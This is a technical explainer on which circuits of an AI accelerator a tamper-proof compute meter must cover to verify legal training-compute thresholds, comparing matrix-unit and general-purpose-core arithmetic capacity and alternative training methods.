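# Which execution units an AI accelerator compute meter must cover

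## What does a compute meter count, and which parts of an AI chip do arithmetic?

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of neural networks at high speed. Developers train the largest models on many thousands of accelerators running together, and governments have begun to treat the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run as a rough sign of how capable the model will be. Today a regulator has to ask the developer for that total. A compute meter, a counter inside the chip that records how much arithmetic the chip has done, would let the regulator get it from the hardware instead. Programmers already use performance counters to tune their code, but they can reset those at will. The party running the chips (the operator) could not reset or alter a meter, so the party checking the operator's reports (the verifier) could rely on the reading.

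How much a verifier can rely on a compute meter's count depends on the meter's coverage, the set of circuits whose work it records. Accelerators do most of their training arithmetic in circuits specialised for multiplying matrices, but other circuits on the same chips can also multiply and add, as can other processors in the same server. A meter that records only the matrix circuits misses any arithmetic done elsewhere.

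### Thresholds in law

Under Article 51(2) of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, regulators presume that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. A floating-point number is the computer's form of scientific notation, with a fixed number of digits and an exponent. The provider of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and takes on extra duties such as model evaluation and incident reporting.

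In the United States, President Biden's order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), set a higher threshold. Developers had to report any system whose training took more than 10^26 operations, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The order is now defunct, according to *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, uses the same number. It sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" and includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer in the total (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same wording (IRMI, *The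 New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*). An earlier version had "computational operations", according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

None of these thresholds mentions a kind of circuit, so a multiplication in a matrix unit counts the same in law as the same multiplication in a CPU. The European wording is the broadest in one respect, since point 67 of the European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Read literally, this goes beyond any count that engineers use, because an assignment only stores a number, and copying a million weights would add a million operations. But the definition leaves out integer arithmetic, which California's wording includes.

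The Commission does not apply the definition so literally. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) lets them estimate training compute by any method, so long as the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 percent. All operations count equally whatever their precision, that is, however many bits each number takes up. The Commission describes two methods. One starts from the hardware:

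C = N · L · H · U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak rate of one chip in operations per second, and U the share of that peak which the chips achieved. The other method starts from the model and, for large language models of the usual design, comes to

C ≈ 6 · P · D

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D the number of training tokens (the pieces of text on which the developer trains it).

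In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) for data centres. With a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50 percent utilisation, the formula gives 6.5 × 10^23 operations. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^26 operations would take 25,000 such chips about 94 days. The Commission does not specify which circuits H refers to, which matters because each kind of arithmetic circuit on a chip has its own peak. The 989 trillion matches Nvidia's figure for the H100's matrix units in 16-bit arithmetic, so using it in the formula measures all the chip's work against the peak of one kind of circuit.

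These estimates come from the developers, and California does not require their publication. SB 53 requires a developer to issue a transparency report with each new frontier model, but the report does not have to include training compute. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model falls under the law.

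### Counting the operations in a matrix product

Engineers normally count one multiplication or one addition as one operation. Chips often do the two together in a multiply-add, which computes a × b + c in a single step. This counts as two operations. Some authors count multiply-adds instead, so their totals for the same job are half as large.

Most of the work in training a neural network consists of matrix products. Take a matrix A with m rows and k columns and a matrix B with k rows and n columns. Their product has m rows and n columns, so it has mn entries. To get one entry, the chip takes a row of A and a column of B, multiplies them number by number, and adds up the results, which takes k multiplications and k − 1 additions. The whole product therefore takes mn(2k − 1) operations. For a 2 × 3 matrix times a 3 × 2 matrix that is 4 × 5 = 20. When k runs into the thousands the missing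 addition makes no difference, and the usual figure is

2mnk

A chip that works in multiply-adds performs exactly this many operations, because it starts each sum from zero and does k additions. Multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows each takes about 137 billion operations.

The Commission's factor of 6 follows from this count. Let A hold mk of the model's parameters, and let B hold one column for each of n tokens. The forward pass, which runs the tokens through these parameters, takes 2mnk operations, or two per parameter per token. In the backward pass, the chip computes two more products of the same size, one to work out how to change each parameter and one to carry the error back to the previous layer. That makes six operations per parameter per token.

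The count does not depend on which circuit does the calculation. A matrix product takes 2mnk operations by this method whether a matrix unit does it in large blocks or a CPU does it a few numbers at a time.

### The parts of an accelerator

Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre GPUs, such as the B200, have a typical layout. Much of the chip consists of more than a hundred repeated blocks that Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. Each block has its own registers, a small and very fast store where arithmetic circuits read their inputs and write their results. The matrix units, general-purpose cores and special-function units in a block all use these registers. The larger caches, the memory and the off-chip links sit around the blocks.

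| Part | What it is for | Arithmetic it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix units (Nvidia: tensor cores) | Multiplying small blocks of matrices in one instruction | Multiply-adds in bulk |
| General-purpose cores (Nvidia: CUDA cores) | Running ordinary program steps on many numbers in parallel, such as normalising values or updating weights | Any multiplication, addition or multiply-add |
| Special-function units | Computing reciprocals, square roots, exponentials and sines | Function values, with some multiplying and adding inside the circuit |
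| Registers and caches | Keeping numbers close to the arithmetic circuits | Very little, though Nvidia's larger cache can add a number to a stored value |
| High-bandwidth memory | Holding the model's weights and intermediate results | None in ordinary designs |
| Control processors | Starting and scheduling work, managing power and security | A little, as in any small processor |
| CPU beside the GPU | Running the operating system, preparing data, launching jobs on the GPU | All kinds, at a much lower rate than the GPU |
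| Network card | Moving data between servers | None on simple cards, all kinds on cards with programmable processors |

Accelerators from other companies divide the work in a similar way. Google's chips pair a matrix unit with a vector unit, and Huawei's pair a "cube unit" with vector units. A vector unit applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and on these chips it does the jobs that general-purpose cores do on a GPU.

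A program's instructions determine which units perform a multiplication, so a matrix product does not have to run on the matrix units. General-purpose cores can do the same 2mnk operations as a series of multiply-adds. Researchers trained neural networks on GPUs this way before 2017, when Nvidia first put tensor cores into a data-centre GPU. General-purpose cores are slower at this, which is why Nvidia added tensor cores, but the arithmetic is the same.

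### A job split between metered and unmetered circuits

To illustrate partial coverage, suppose that an agreement limits training runs to 10^26 operations, and that the verifier has metered only the matrix units on each chip in a cluster. Across the cluster, the matrix units can do 10^24 operations a day, and the unmetered general-purpose cores can do 5 × 10^22, one twentieth as many. The operator wants a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

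If the run uses only the matrix units, it takes 120 days and the meters show that it exceeds the limit of 10^26 operations. If a quarter of the arithmetic runs on the general-purpose cores, which the meters don't cover, the meters read 9 × 10^25 and the run seems to comply. But the slower cores need 600 days for those 3 × 10^25 operations, so the run takes five times as long. An operator in more of a hurry might use both kinds of circuit for 100 days and then stop. The meters would read exactly 10^26, but the true total would be 1.05 × 10^26, 5 percent over the limit.

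The example flatters the operator, since it assumes that every circuit runs at its peak all the time and that the work divides cleanly. Even so, there is a limit to what the operator can hide. The true total is the meter's reading plus whatever the uncovered units did, and the uncovered units cannot have done more than their capacity multiplied by the time that passed:

true total ≤ reading + uncovered capacity × time

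A verifier who knows how long the chips were running can therefore put a ceiling on the true total even if the meter covers only some of the units. The ceiling is more useful when the uncovered capacity is small relative to the covered capacity. At a ratio of one to twenty, a cluster that keeps its matrix units busy does little arithmetic that the meter misses. If the uncovered units were half as fast as the matrix units, the same 100 days would produce 1.5 × 10^26 operations while the meter recorded 10^26.

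A 5 percent error from a gap in coverage can matter even though the Commission accepts a 30 percent error from developers. The Commission's margin allows for honest uncertainty, where an estimate may be too high or too low. A gap in coverage always lowers the reading, and an operator who knows about it can exploit it.

### What proposals ask a meter to record

The fullest list comes from O'Gara and colleagues, who wrote up a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They want secure meters to count five things:

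- the volume of memory transfers
- the volume of data leaving and entering the chip
- the number of arithmetic operations
- the total number of instructions
- the use of tensor cores

O'Gara and colleagues list arithmetic operations and tensor core usage separately, which suggests that they did not expect a tensor core count to cover all the arithmetic on the chip. They do not specify which circuits the arithmetic count has to include, so a meter could satisfy the list and still miss the special-function units or the control processors. A verifier could check the arithmetic count against the other entries. If a chip issued many instructions and moved a lot of data while its tensor cores stood idle, that would at least need an explanation.

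O'Gara and colleagues also require that users cannot control the meter's values or reset them, except on agreed occasions such as the renewal of a licence to run the chip. The running total must survive a loss of power. Since flash memory is slow to write and wears out, they suggest saving the total to flash perhaps once an hour, with a capacitor to power a last save when the supply fails. The chip would sign its readings with a secret key, so that a verifier can tell that they came from that device.

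A compute meter records arithmetic whatever its purpose, but the European Commission lets providers leave some work on the same chips out of the legal total, including model evaluations, failed experiments, the training of reward models (auxiliary models that score the main model's outputs) and the recomputation of intermediate results to save memory. A meter that covers every execution unit therefore gives an upper limit on the legal total, and a developer who wants to show a lower figure has to account for the difference. If the meter misses some units, the legal total could be higher than its reading.

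Some proposals would build the meter into a larger system. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a tamper-proof enclosure that holds the AI chip and a second, "guarantee" processor. The second processor sits between the chip and the outside world, with access to the data and instructions passing through and to some of the chip's internal state. Combined reports from many enclosures could certify that training a model took less than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact number. States could use such certificates to assure one another that nobody has trained a model above an agreed limit. The certificates need a reliable operation count from each chip, which traffic alone cannot provide because a chip can do a great deal of arithmetic on data that never leaves it.

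*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) starts from the same kind of limit but measures chip use in chip-hours. A data centre would register what each of its chips did, and the verifier would check the register, partly by re-running some of the declared jobs. The operator would then show that too few chip-hours remained unexplained for a forbidden training run. This method doesn't count operations inside the chip, so it doesn't need to track which circuits did the work. It does need a figure for the most arithmetic a chip can do in an hour, and that figure must include every circuit that can contribute for the argument to be safe. The re-running also has to take place in a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart consider a demanding requirement.

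## How much of training is matrix multiplication, and could it be made less?

When an honest operator trains a large language model with ordinary software, the amount of arithmetic that a matrix-only meter misses depends on the model's structure.

### Counting one layer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass each token through several dozen layers of the same design. Between layers, a token is a row of d numbers, where d is the model's width. Each layer has an attention block, which passes information between tokens, followed by a feed-forward block, which transforms each token separately.

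The attention block multiplies the token's row by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value, and later multiplies the result by a fourth. Each matrix is d × d, so the four have 4d² parameters in total. The feed-forward block normally widens the row to 4d numbers and narrows it again, using two matrices of 4d² parameters each. The layer therefore has 12d² parameters, and its forward pass takes two operations per parameter, or 24d² operations per token.

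Attention also needs two products that involve no parameters. The chip multiplies each token's query by the keys of all n tokens in the text, which yields n scores, and then adds up the n values weighted by those scores. Each of these takes 2nd operations per token, so the matrix products in a layer come to

24d² + 4nd

A language model lets a token draw only on earlier tokens, so a program that skips the later ones saves half of the 4nd.

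The rest of the layer works on one number or one row at a time. Normalisation rescales each row to keep its values in a steady range. An activation function applies a nonlinear change to each of the 4d numbers in the feed-forward block. Softmax takes the exponential of each attention score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to one. It does this separately for each of the h "heads", the parallel parts into which a model splits its attention. The table gives the number of operations in the forward pass for one token with d = 4,096, n = 4,096 and h = 32, assuming five operations for each activation and four for each softmax score.

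| Step | Formula | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|
| Products with weight matrices | 24d² | 403 million |
| Attention products | 4nd | 67 million |
| Softmax | 4hn | 524,000 |
| Activation function | 20d | 82,000 |
| Two normalisations | 8d | 33,000 |
| Adding each block's output to its input | 2d | 8,000 |

The last four rows add up to about 650,000 operations against 470 million, or 0.14 percent. Counting twice as many operations for each exponential and activation would raise this to 0.27 percent. The backward pass roughly triples the matrix work but also adds element-wise steps, so the share for training is about the same.

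Longer texts raise the element-wise share, but it stays below h/d, which is 0.8 percent for this model. Softmax and the attention products both grow in proportion to n, and h/d is the ratio of softmax to attention products.

Real designs differ a little from the standard one. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which also has a width of 4,096, uses three feed-forward matrices and smaller matrices for keys and values, so its layers take 26d² operations instead of 24d². The attention term varies more. The European Commission's formula, 6 · P · D, covers only products with parameters, so it leaves out the 4nd. When n equals d, a matrix meter would read about 17 percent above the formula even if the developer reported the run honestly. The gap shrinks for wide models and short texts. *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025) reports that the weight matrices account for over 90 percent of all operations in a model with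 30 billion parameters.

### The weight update

After each batch of tokens, the chip updates the weights with a rule called an optimiser. The usual one, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter and takes about 15 element-wise operations per parameter per update. The forward and backward passes take six operations per parameter for every token, so with B tokens in the batch the optimiser's share is

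15 / 6B = 2.5 / B

That is 0.06 percent for a single text of 4,096 tokens, and 0.002 percent for 131,072 tokens, which is a small batch for a large model. Measurements of running time agree with the formula. Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025), in *Chopper*, found that the optimiser took a marginal share of Llama 3 8B's training time, and that its duration stayed constant as they varied batch size and text length.

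Some newer optimisers do far more work per update. They put each weight matrix's update through the Newton-Schulz method, a series of matrix products that makes the update's strength more even across directions. *Dion3* (2026) gives the example of fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 32 Nvidia H100 chips, with a batch of 64 texts of 2,048 tokens. The forward and backward passes would take 4.35 seconds and the Newton-Schulz step 0.9 seconds, or 17 percent of the total. With a batch eight times as large, the step's share would fall to about 2.5 percent. A matrix meter would record the Newton-Schulz products wherever the software runs them on matrix units, although the Commission's formula leaves them out.

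### Few operations, much of the time

The element-wise steps account for a far larger share of the running time than of the operations. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) measured both shares for one layer of BERT-large, a Google language model, on Nvidia's V100 GPU.

| Kind of work | Share of operations (%) | Share of running time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix products | 99.80 | 61.0 |
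| Normalisation and softmax | 0.17 | 25.5 |
| Other element-wise steps | 0.03 | 13.5 |

Their operation count is close to what the formulas above predict. For BERT-large, with a width of 1,024, 16 heads and texts of 512 tokens, the formulas give an element-wise share of 0.23 percent, and the measured share was 0.20 percent. Per operation, though, normalisation and softmax took about 250 times as long as the matrix products.

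The V100 is now several generations old, and software has improved since. Kurzynski and colleagues repeated the exercise on eight AMD MI300X accelerators, with batches of one to four texts of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. Matrix products took about 60 percent of the time in the forward and backward passes. This is close to the 2020 figure but excludes attention, which they timed separately. Their software used FlashAttention, which computes attention in small tiles, keeps intermediate results on the chip, and mixes matrix products with softmax. Work that uses the matrix units at least some of the time therefore took well over 60 percent. Normalisation accounted for most of the rest. The test did not use a compiler that merges small steps, so a well-tuned training run would probably spend less time on them.

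Memory is the main reason for the mismatch between operations and time. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes 137 billion operations on about 100 megabytes of 16-bit numbers, so the chip does more than a thousand operations for every byte it moves. Adding two rows of these numbers moves six bytes per operation, because each addition reads two numbers and writes one. The MI300X can move 5.3 trillion bytes a second to and from its memory, enough for about 0.9 trillion such additions. Its matrix units can do up to 1,300 trillion operations a second. If the numbers start and end in memory, element-wise work runs about 1,500 times slower than the matrix units' peak, however many arithmetic circuits the chip has.

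Softmax is also slow because few circuits can compute the exponentials it requires. On the H100, each of the chip's repeated blocks can do 4,096 matrix operations per clock cycle but only 16 exponentials, according to *Integrated electro-optic attention nonlinearities for transformers* (2026). In the same paper's measurements of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 8,192-token texts, softmax accounted for 0.56 percent of the operations but 22 percent of the time. Merging the steps of attention, as FlashAttention does, reduces that time considerably, but the limit on exponentials remains.

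A verifier learns little from how long the matrix units are idle, because they may be idle for a third of an honest run. Counting operations is a better measure. If the software sends every matrix product to the matrix units, a meter that covers only those units misses about 0.14 percent of the arithmetic at a width of 4,096, and less than 1 percent with very long texts. On a run of 10^26 operations, 0.14 percent is 1.4 × 10^23, far inside the Commission's 30 percent margin.

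### Ternary weights

An operator might instead keep the meter's reading low by changing the mathematics so that the model needs fewer matrix products. The best-developed candidate is BitNet, a family of methods from Microsoft Research that restricts each weight to −1, 0 or +1 and uses one scaling factor for each matrix. Multiplying a number by such a ternary weight means adding, subtracting or skipping it. Researchers developed the method because the finished models need little memory and run quickly on a CPU.

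Training, however, also requires a finer copy of every weight, called a latent, because a weight with only three values cannot record a small improvement. The forward pass rounds the latents to ternary values, and the backward pass updates them as if no rounding had happened. *Lost in the bf16 Cast* (Sahai, Raj and Srivastava, 2026) explains that a ternary weight changes only when its latent crosses a threshold, which is half the average size of the latents in its matrix. The paper also reports fine-tuning a ternary model with one billion parameters at a very low learning rate and exporting it with the maker's own tool, which first rounds the latents from 32 bits to 16. The rounding reversed 96 percent of the cases in which fine-tuning had changed a weight from zero to nonzero. The model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 59 percent to under 1 percent when answers had to be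 in the right format, and to 47 percent under looser marking. At the maker's recommended learning rate, the export did no measurable harm.

The backward pass also limits how much ordinary arithmetic ternary weights can remove. Training needs three products for each weight matrix. The forward product and the one that carries the error back both use the weights, so in principle both could be ternary. The third multiplies the error by the layer's inputs, neither of which is ternary. Even a perfect implementation would therefore leave a third of the work on weight matrices as ordinary multiplication, along with the attention products.

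Existing systems do not get that far. Among the works cited here, the largest model trained with ternary rounding in the loop has eight billion parameters and comes from OpenBMB, a Chinese open-source group. *BitCPM-CANN-8B-unquantized*, the version meant for further training, keeps full-precision latents and only simulates the ternary weights. During training, each Huawei chip sustained 148 trillion floating-point operations a second, almost as many as the 155 trillion for the ordinary version, according to OpenBMB's *BitCPM4-CANN-8B*.

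The evidence on quality is mixed. *BitNet* (Wang et al., 2025) reports that ternary models match ordinary ones of the same size trained on the same number of tokens. OpenBMB compared each of its ternary models with a full-precision counterpart on 11 tests, and its eight-billion-parameter model averaged 77.8 against 81.3. On the school mathematics test, it scored almost six points lower. The three-billion-parameter model kept 97.2 percent of its counterpart's average score and the larger one 95.7 percent, so the gap does not seem to close with size. In *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang et al., 2025), Microsoft's two-billion-parameter BitNet b1.58 2B4T, trained on four trillion tokens, averaged 54.2, one point behind the best of five ordinary models of similar size and ahead of the other four. Those models had different training data, so the comparison is weak evidence of how ternary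 weights affect quality.

Even people who want a ternary model may do best to train mostly in ordinary arithmetic. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) describes ParetoQ, a study of models with up to eight billion parameters, in which spending about 90 percent of the training budget in full precision and then switching to low-bit weights beat low-bit training from the start. For its Falcon models, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi gets an ordinary 16-bit model and a ternary one from the same training run. Researchers have also converted finished models of up to 235 billion parameters to ternary weights, but a matrix meter would already have recorded the ordinary training.

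### Language models without matrix multiplication

BitNet keeps the attention products, whose factors both change with the input. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (*Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling*, 2024) tried making those factors ternary too, but the model failed to learn. They then replaced attention with a recurrent layer, which carries a running summary from one token to the next and updates it by element-wise multiplication. With ternary weights everywhere else, the model needs no ordinary matrix products.

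Zhu and colleagues' largest model had 2.7 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. It averaged 49.9 on six tests, against 50.7 for a transformer of the same size. They argue that the gap narrows as models grow. The gap was 0.8 points at 370 million parameters, 1.8 at 1.3 billion and 0.8 at 2.7 billion, and the smallest models had much less training data, so the test scores are weak evidence of a trend. They also extended the curves of training loss (the model's average error in predicting the next token) and projected that the two designs would reach the same loss at about 10^23 operations. By the 6 · P · D formula, their largest run took about 1.6 × 10^21 operations, so the projection extends to about 60 times the compute of that run.

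"MatMul-free" describes the finished model. In Zhu and colleagues' training algorithm, the backward pass through each ternary layer still contains two ordinary matrix products. Their hardware figures are consistent with this. The largest run took eight H100s for 173 hours, at about 325 trillion operations per second per chip, a third of the matrix units' peak. The general-purpose cores have a much lower peak, so the matrix units must have performed most of the operations.

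Follow-up work has stayed small in scale. *Reservoir Computing inspired Matrix Multiplication-free Language Model* (2025) used a single H100 and models with fewer than 400 million parameters. It cut the number of parameters by up to 19 percent, but loss rose slightly.

### Additions in place of multiplications

Other researchers have removed the multiplications but kept the structure of the matrix product. AdderNet, an image-recognition network, measures how well an input matches a filter by adding up differences instead of products. Zhu and colleagues regard it as a method for vision, not language. They also mention work by Kosson and colleagues, who replaced the multiplications during training with simpler approximations and report little loss of performance.

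This last approach is the only one here that removes ordinary multiplication from the whole training process. On existing chips, it would not save an operator anything. Their matrix units multiply and add in fixed steps and cannot run the substitute arithmetic, so it would have to run on the general-purpose cores. Those cores use one instruction for an addition and one for a complete multiply-add, so a product built from approximations and additions needs at least as many instructions as the ordinary version on the same cores, and gives a less exact answer.

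### Table lookup, Fourier and state-space layers

Table lookup replaces arithmetic with stored results. If one of the two matrices is known in advance, the computer can store its products with a set of typical inputs, then fetch the entries closest to the actual inputs and add them together. Fetches aren't arithmetic, so this would lower the reading of even a meter that covered every arithmetic circuit. But in training the weights change after every batch, so the computer would have to update the tables each time. Published work has mainly applied the method to networks that are already trained.

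Fourier layers replace attention with a Fourier transform, a fixed formula that mixes information across the text without weights. Google's FNet, a model on the scale of BERT, reached 92 to 97 percent of BERT's accuracy on a standard set of language tests. For d = 4,096 and n = 4,096, the transform takes roughly a quarter of a million operations per token. But FNet keeps the feed-forward block, which takes 16d², or 268 million, so over 99 percent of the operations would still be matrix products. FNet also lets every token draw on later ones, so it can't generate text without changes.

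State-space layers, the best known of which is Mamba, keep a small memory for each of several thousand channels and update it with every token. They take much less computation than attention on long texts, and companies use them in released models such as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, a hybrid of Mamba and attention layers. In the original Mamba layer, the weight matrices before and after the memory take 12d² operations per token, about 200 million at d = 4,096, while updating the memory takes perhaps 1.3 million. That would put the element-wise share at about 0.6 percent, several times the transformer's 0.14 percent but still small. Mamba-2 has a larger memory and recasts the updates as matrix products so that matrix units can speed them up. Researchers have also made a ternary Mamba from an existing full-precision Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters.

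### The distance to frontier scale

By the 6 · P · D formula, training BitNet b1.58 2B4T took about 4.8 × 10^22 operations, roughly 2,000 times fewer than the 10^26 threshold in the California and New York laws. Like the other ternary models, it was trained with latent weights and an ordinary backward pass. No published method comes close to training a frontier model without matrix products, and the few that remove multiplication would not reduce the number of instructions general-purpose cores have to run. An operator who wanted to keep a frontier training run off the matrix units would do better to compute the ordinary products on other circuits. How long that takes depends first on how much arithmetic those circuits can do.

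## How much arithmetic can the general-purpose and vector units do?

How much arithmetic the general-purpose cores can do on the A100, Nvidia's 2020 data-centre GPU, depends on the number format. NVIDIA (2020) gives them a peak of 19.5 trillion operations per second in fp32, the ordinary 32-bit floating-point format. It gives the tensor cores a peak of 312 trillion in fp16, a 16-bit version with less range and precision, which is 16 times as many. But the general-purpose cores can also run fp16, at up to 78 trillion operations per second, so the ratio is only 4 to 1 when both use the same format.

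A peak rate is the number of circuits, times the operations each can do per clock cycle, times the number of cycles per second. Real programs fall short of this rate, sometimes far short. The peak rate is therefore an upper limit on the arithmetic a meter could miss, and an operator would hide less in practice.

### One instruction, many multiply-adds

A general-purpose core does one multiply-add per instruction. It reads three numbers from the registers (a, b and c) and writes one back (a × b + c). First, the chip's control circuits have to fetch the instruction, decode it and schedule it for when its inputs are ready. A GPU spreads this overhead by issuing each instruction to 32 program threads at once, but each of the 32 multiply-adds still needs its own three reads and one write. A vector unit works similarly, with a separate set of inputs for each position in the vector.

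A tensor core instruction computes A × B + C for three small matrices. On the V100, the A100's predecessor, each tensor core does 64 multiply-adds per cycle, the number needed to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices. It reads 48 numbers, 16 each for A, B and C, and writes 16, so it moves 64 numbers. General-purpose cores doing the same product as 64 separate multiply-adds would read 192 numbers and write 64, a total of 256.

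The difference arises because the tensor core reads each number in A only once but uses it in four multiplications, one for each column of B. Multiplying two n × n blocks takes n³ multiply-adds. A matrix unit moves 4n² numbers to do this, while separate multiply-adds would move 4n³, so the matrix unit moves 1/n as many numbers per multiply-add.

Google's matrix units use a larger block, so they reuse each number more. They are systolic arrays, which the textbook chapter *AI Acceleration* describes as grids of processing elements that compute in rhythm and pass data to their neighbours. A number enters at one edge of the grid and is multiplied at each element it passes, without being read from the registers again.

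Without this reuse, the registers could not keep so many multipliers busy. Each of the A100's repeated blocks has 64 general-purpose cores, which need up to 192 numbers per cycle, and four tensor cores, which together do 1,024 multiply-adds per cycle. As separate instructions, those multiply-adds would need 3,072 numbers per cycle.

The multipliers in a matrix unit are also smaller. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles. An fp32 number has 24 significant binary digits and an fp16 number has 11, so an fp16 multiplier takes about a fifth of the space of an fp32 multiplier. Tensor cores usually multiply narrow numbers and add up the products in fp32, which limits the rounding error in long sums.

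Saving on instructions does not by itself make a unit much faster, as the A100's 64-bit arithmetic shows. One 64-bit matrix instruction replaces eight ordinary multiply-adds, which NVIDIA says reduces instruction fetches, scheduling and register reads. Yet at 64 bits the tensor cores are only twice as fast as the general-purpose cores, at 19.5 trillion operations per second against 9.7 trillion. The much larger gaps at 16 bits and below depend on the tensor cores having many more small multipliers than the general-purpose cores.

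### Nvidia's chips at 16 bits

Nvidia often quotes a tensor core rate "with sparsity", which is double the normal (dense) rate. If a program has set two of every four weights to zero, the tensor core can skip the multiplications by zero, and the higher rate counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. A meter that recorded only the multiplications performed would show half the advertised figure. In 2020, Nvidia called training with sparse weights without losing accuracy an active area of research, so dense rates are the better guide to training.

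The table gives dense peak rates in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | Tensor cores, fp16 | General-purpose cores, fp16 | General-purpose cores, fp32 | Ratio, fp16 to fp16 | Ratio, fp16 to fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 31.4 | 15.7 | 4 | 8 |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 78 | 19.5 | 4 | 16 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 134 | 67 | 7.4 | 15 |
| Blackwell (2024) | 2,500 | no figure | 80 | about 16 if fp16 runs at twice the fp32 rate | 31 |
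| Rubin (2026) | 4,000 | no figure | 130 | about 15 on the same assumption | 31 |

The H100 figures are for the finished chip. At launch, NVIDIA (2022) gave preliminary rates of 1,000 trillion operations per second for the tensor cores at fp16 and 120 trillion for the general-purpose cores. For Blackwell, NVIDIA lists 10,000 trillion fp16 operations per second for a pair of GPUs with sparsity, which comes to 2,500 trillion for one GPU without sparsity. For its Rubin systems, NVIDIA lists the rate without sparsity directly.

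The Blackwell and Rubin specifications don't give an fp16 rate for the general-purpose cores. The cores can do fp16 arithmetic, since NVIDIA lists it among the formats they handle on Blackwell Ultra, an upgraded Blackwell. On the V100 and H100, they run fp16 at twice the fp32 rate. If that holds for the newer chips, the like-for-like ratio has roughly quadrupled since the A100. If fp16 runs no faster than fp32 on them, the ratio is 31.

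The layout of the blocks explains most of the rise. Between the A100 and the H100, Nvidia doubled both the number of general-purpose cores per block, from 64 to 128, and the rate of the block's tensor cores, so the ratio of the tensor cores' rate to the fp32 rate barely moved. In their Hot Chips slides, Tirumala and Wong (2024) show that Blackwell's tensor cores do 4,096 fp16 multiply-adds per block per cycle, twice as many as the H100's. The number of general-purpose cores per block stayed at 128.

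The like-for-like comparison also depends on which 16-bit format a developer uses. Many train in bf16, which has the range of fp32 but fewer significant digits than fp16. The A100's general-purpose cores reach only 39 trillion operations per second in bf16, half their fp16 rate, so the tensor cores are 8 times as fast. The H100's general-purpose cores are equally fast in both formats. In bf16, therefore, the gap hardly changed between the two chips and widened sharply with Blackwell.

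The A100's fp16 rate of 78 trillion operations per second is four times its fp32 rate, while the V100's and H100's fp16 rates are only twice their fp32 rates. On some of Nvidia's chips from 2018, ordinary fp16 instructions ran on the tensor cores' hardware, and the A100 may work the same way. If it does, a meter wired to the tensor cores' multipliers would record these operations, but a meter that counted tensor core instructions would miss them.

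### Eight-bit and four-bit formats

Developers increasingly train in 8-bit floating point (fp8), and Nvidia's newest chips also support a 4-bit training format. Tensor cores run faster on narrower number formats. The next table compares their dense rates with the general-purpose cores' fp32 rate, again in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | Tensor cores, fp8 | Tensor cores, 4-bit | General-purpose cores, fp32 | Ratio at fp8 | Ratio at 4 bits |
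|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | none | 67 | 30 | none |
| Blackwell | 5,000 | 10,000 | 80 | 63 | 125 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 5,000 | 15,000 | 83 | 60 | 180 |
| Rubin | 17,500 | 35,000 | 130 | 135 | 269 |

In slides on the A100, Nvidia puts the tensor cores at 32 times the fp32 multiply-add rate for 8-bit integers, 64 times for 4-bit integers and 256 times for single-bit numbers.

Much of the gap between the tensor cores' fp8 rate and the general-purpose cores' fp32 rate is real, even though the formats differ. The general-purpose cores have no fast fp8 multiply-add, so a developer who moved an fp8 training job to them would have to do the same number of operations in a wider format. The fair comparison is with the fastest format those cores support that is accurate enough for the job. On the H100, that is fp16 at 134 trillion operations per second, which gives a ratio of 15. If fp16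 runs at twice the fp32 rate on Blackwell and Rubin, the ratios in the table would halve, leaving Rubin's at 67 for fp8 and 135 for 4 bits.

The gap narrows again in formats wider than 16 bits. The H100's tensor cores cannot multiply fp32 matrices directly, so NVIDIA lists the same 67 trillion operations per second for matrix and ordinary fp32 work. For Rubin, it lists 400 trillion for matrices, about three times the 130 trillion for the general-purpose cores. Rubin's tensor cores reach 400 trillion by emulation, making several passes over narrower numbers and combining the results.

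A meter on the multipliers would count the narrow operations used to emulate fp32, so its reading could be several times the number of fp32 operations in the program. Rubin's tensor cores can do 2,000 trillion operations per second in tf32, a format with the range of fp32 and about the precision of fp16. That is five times their rate for emulated fp32. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) also counts the operations that the silicon performs, in whatever format it runs. Overcounting is acceptable to a verifier who wants an upper limit, but an honest operator would need to explain the difference.

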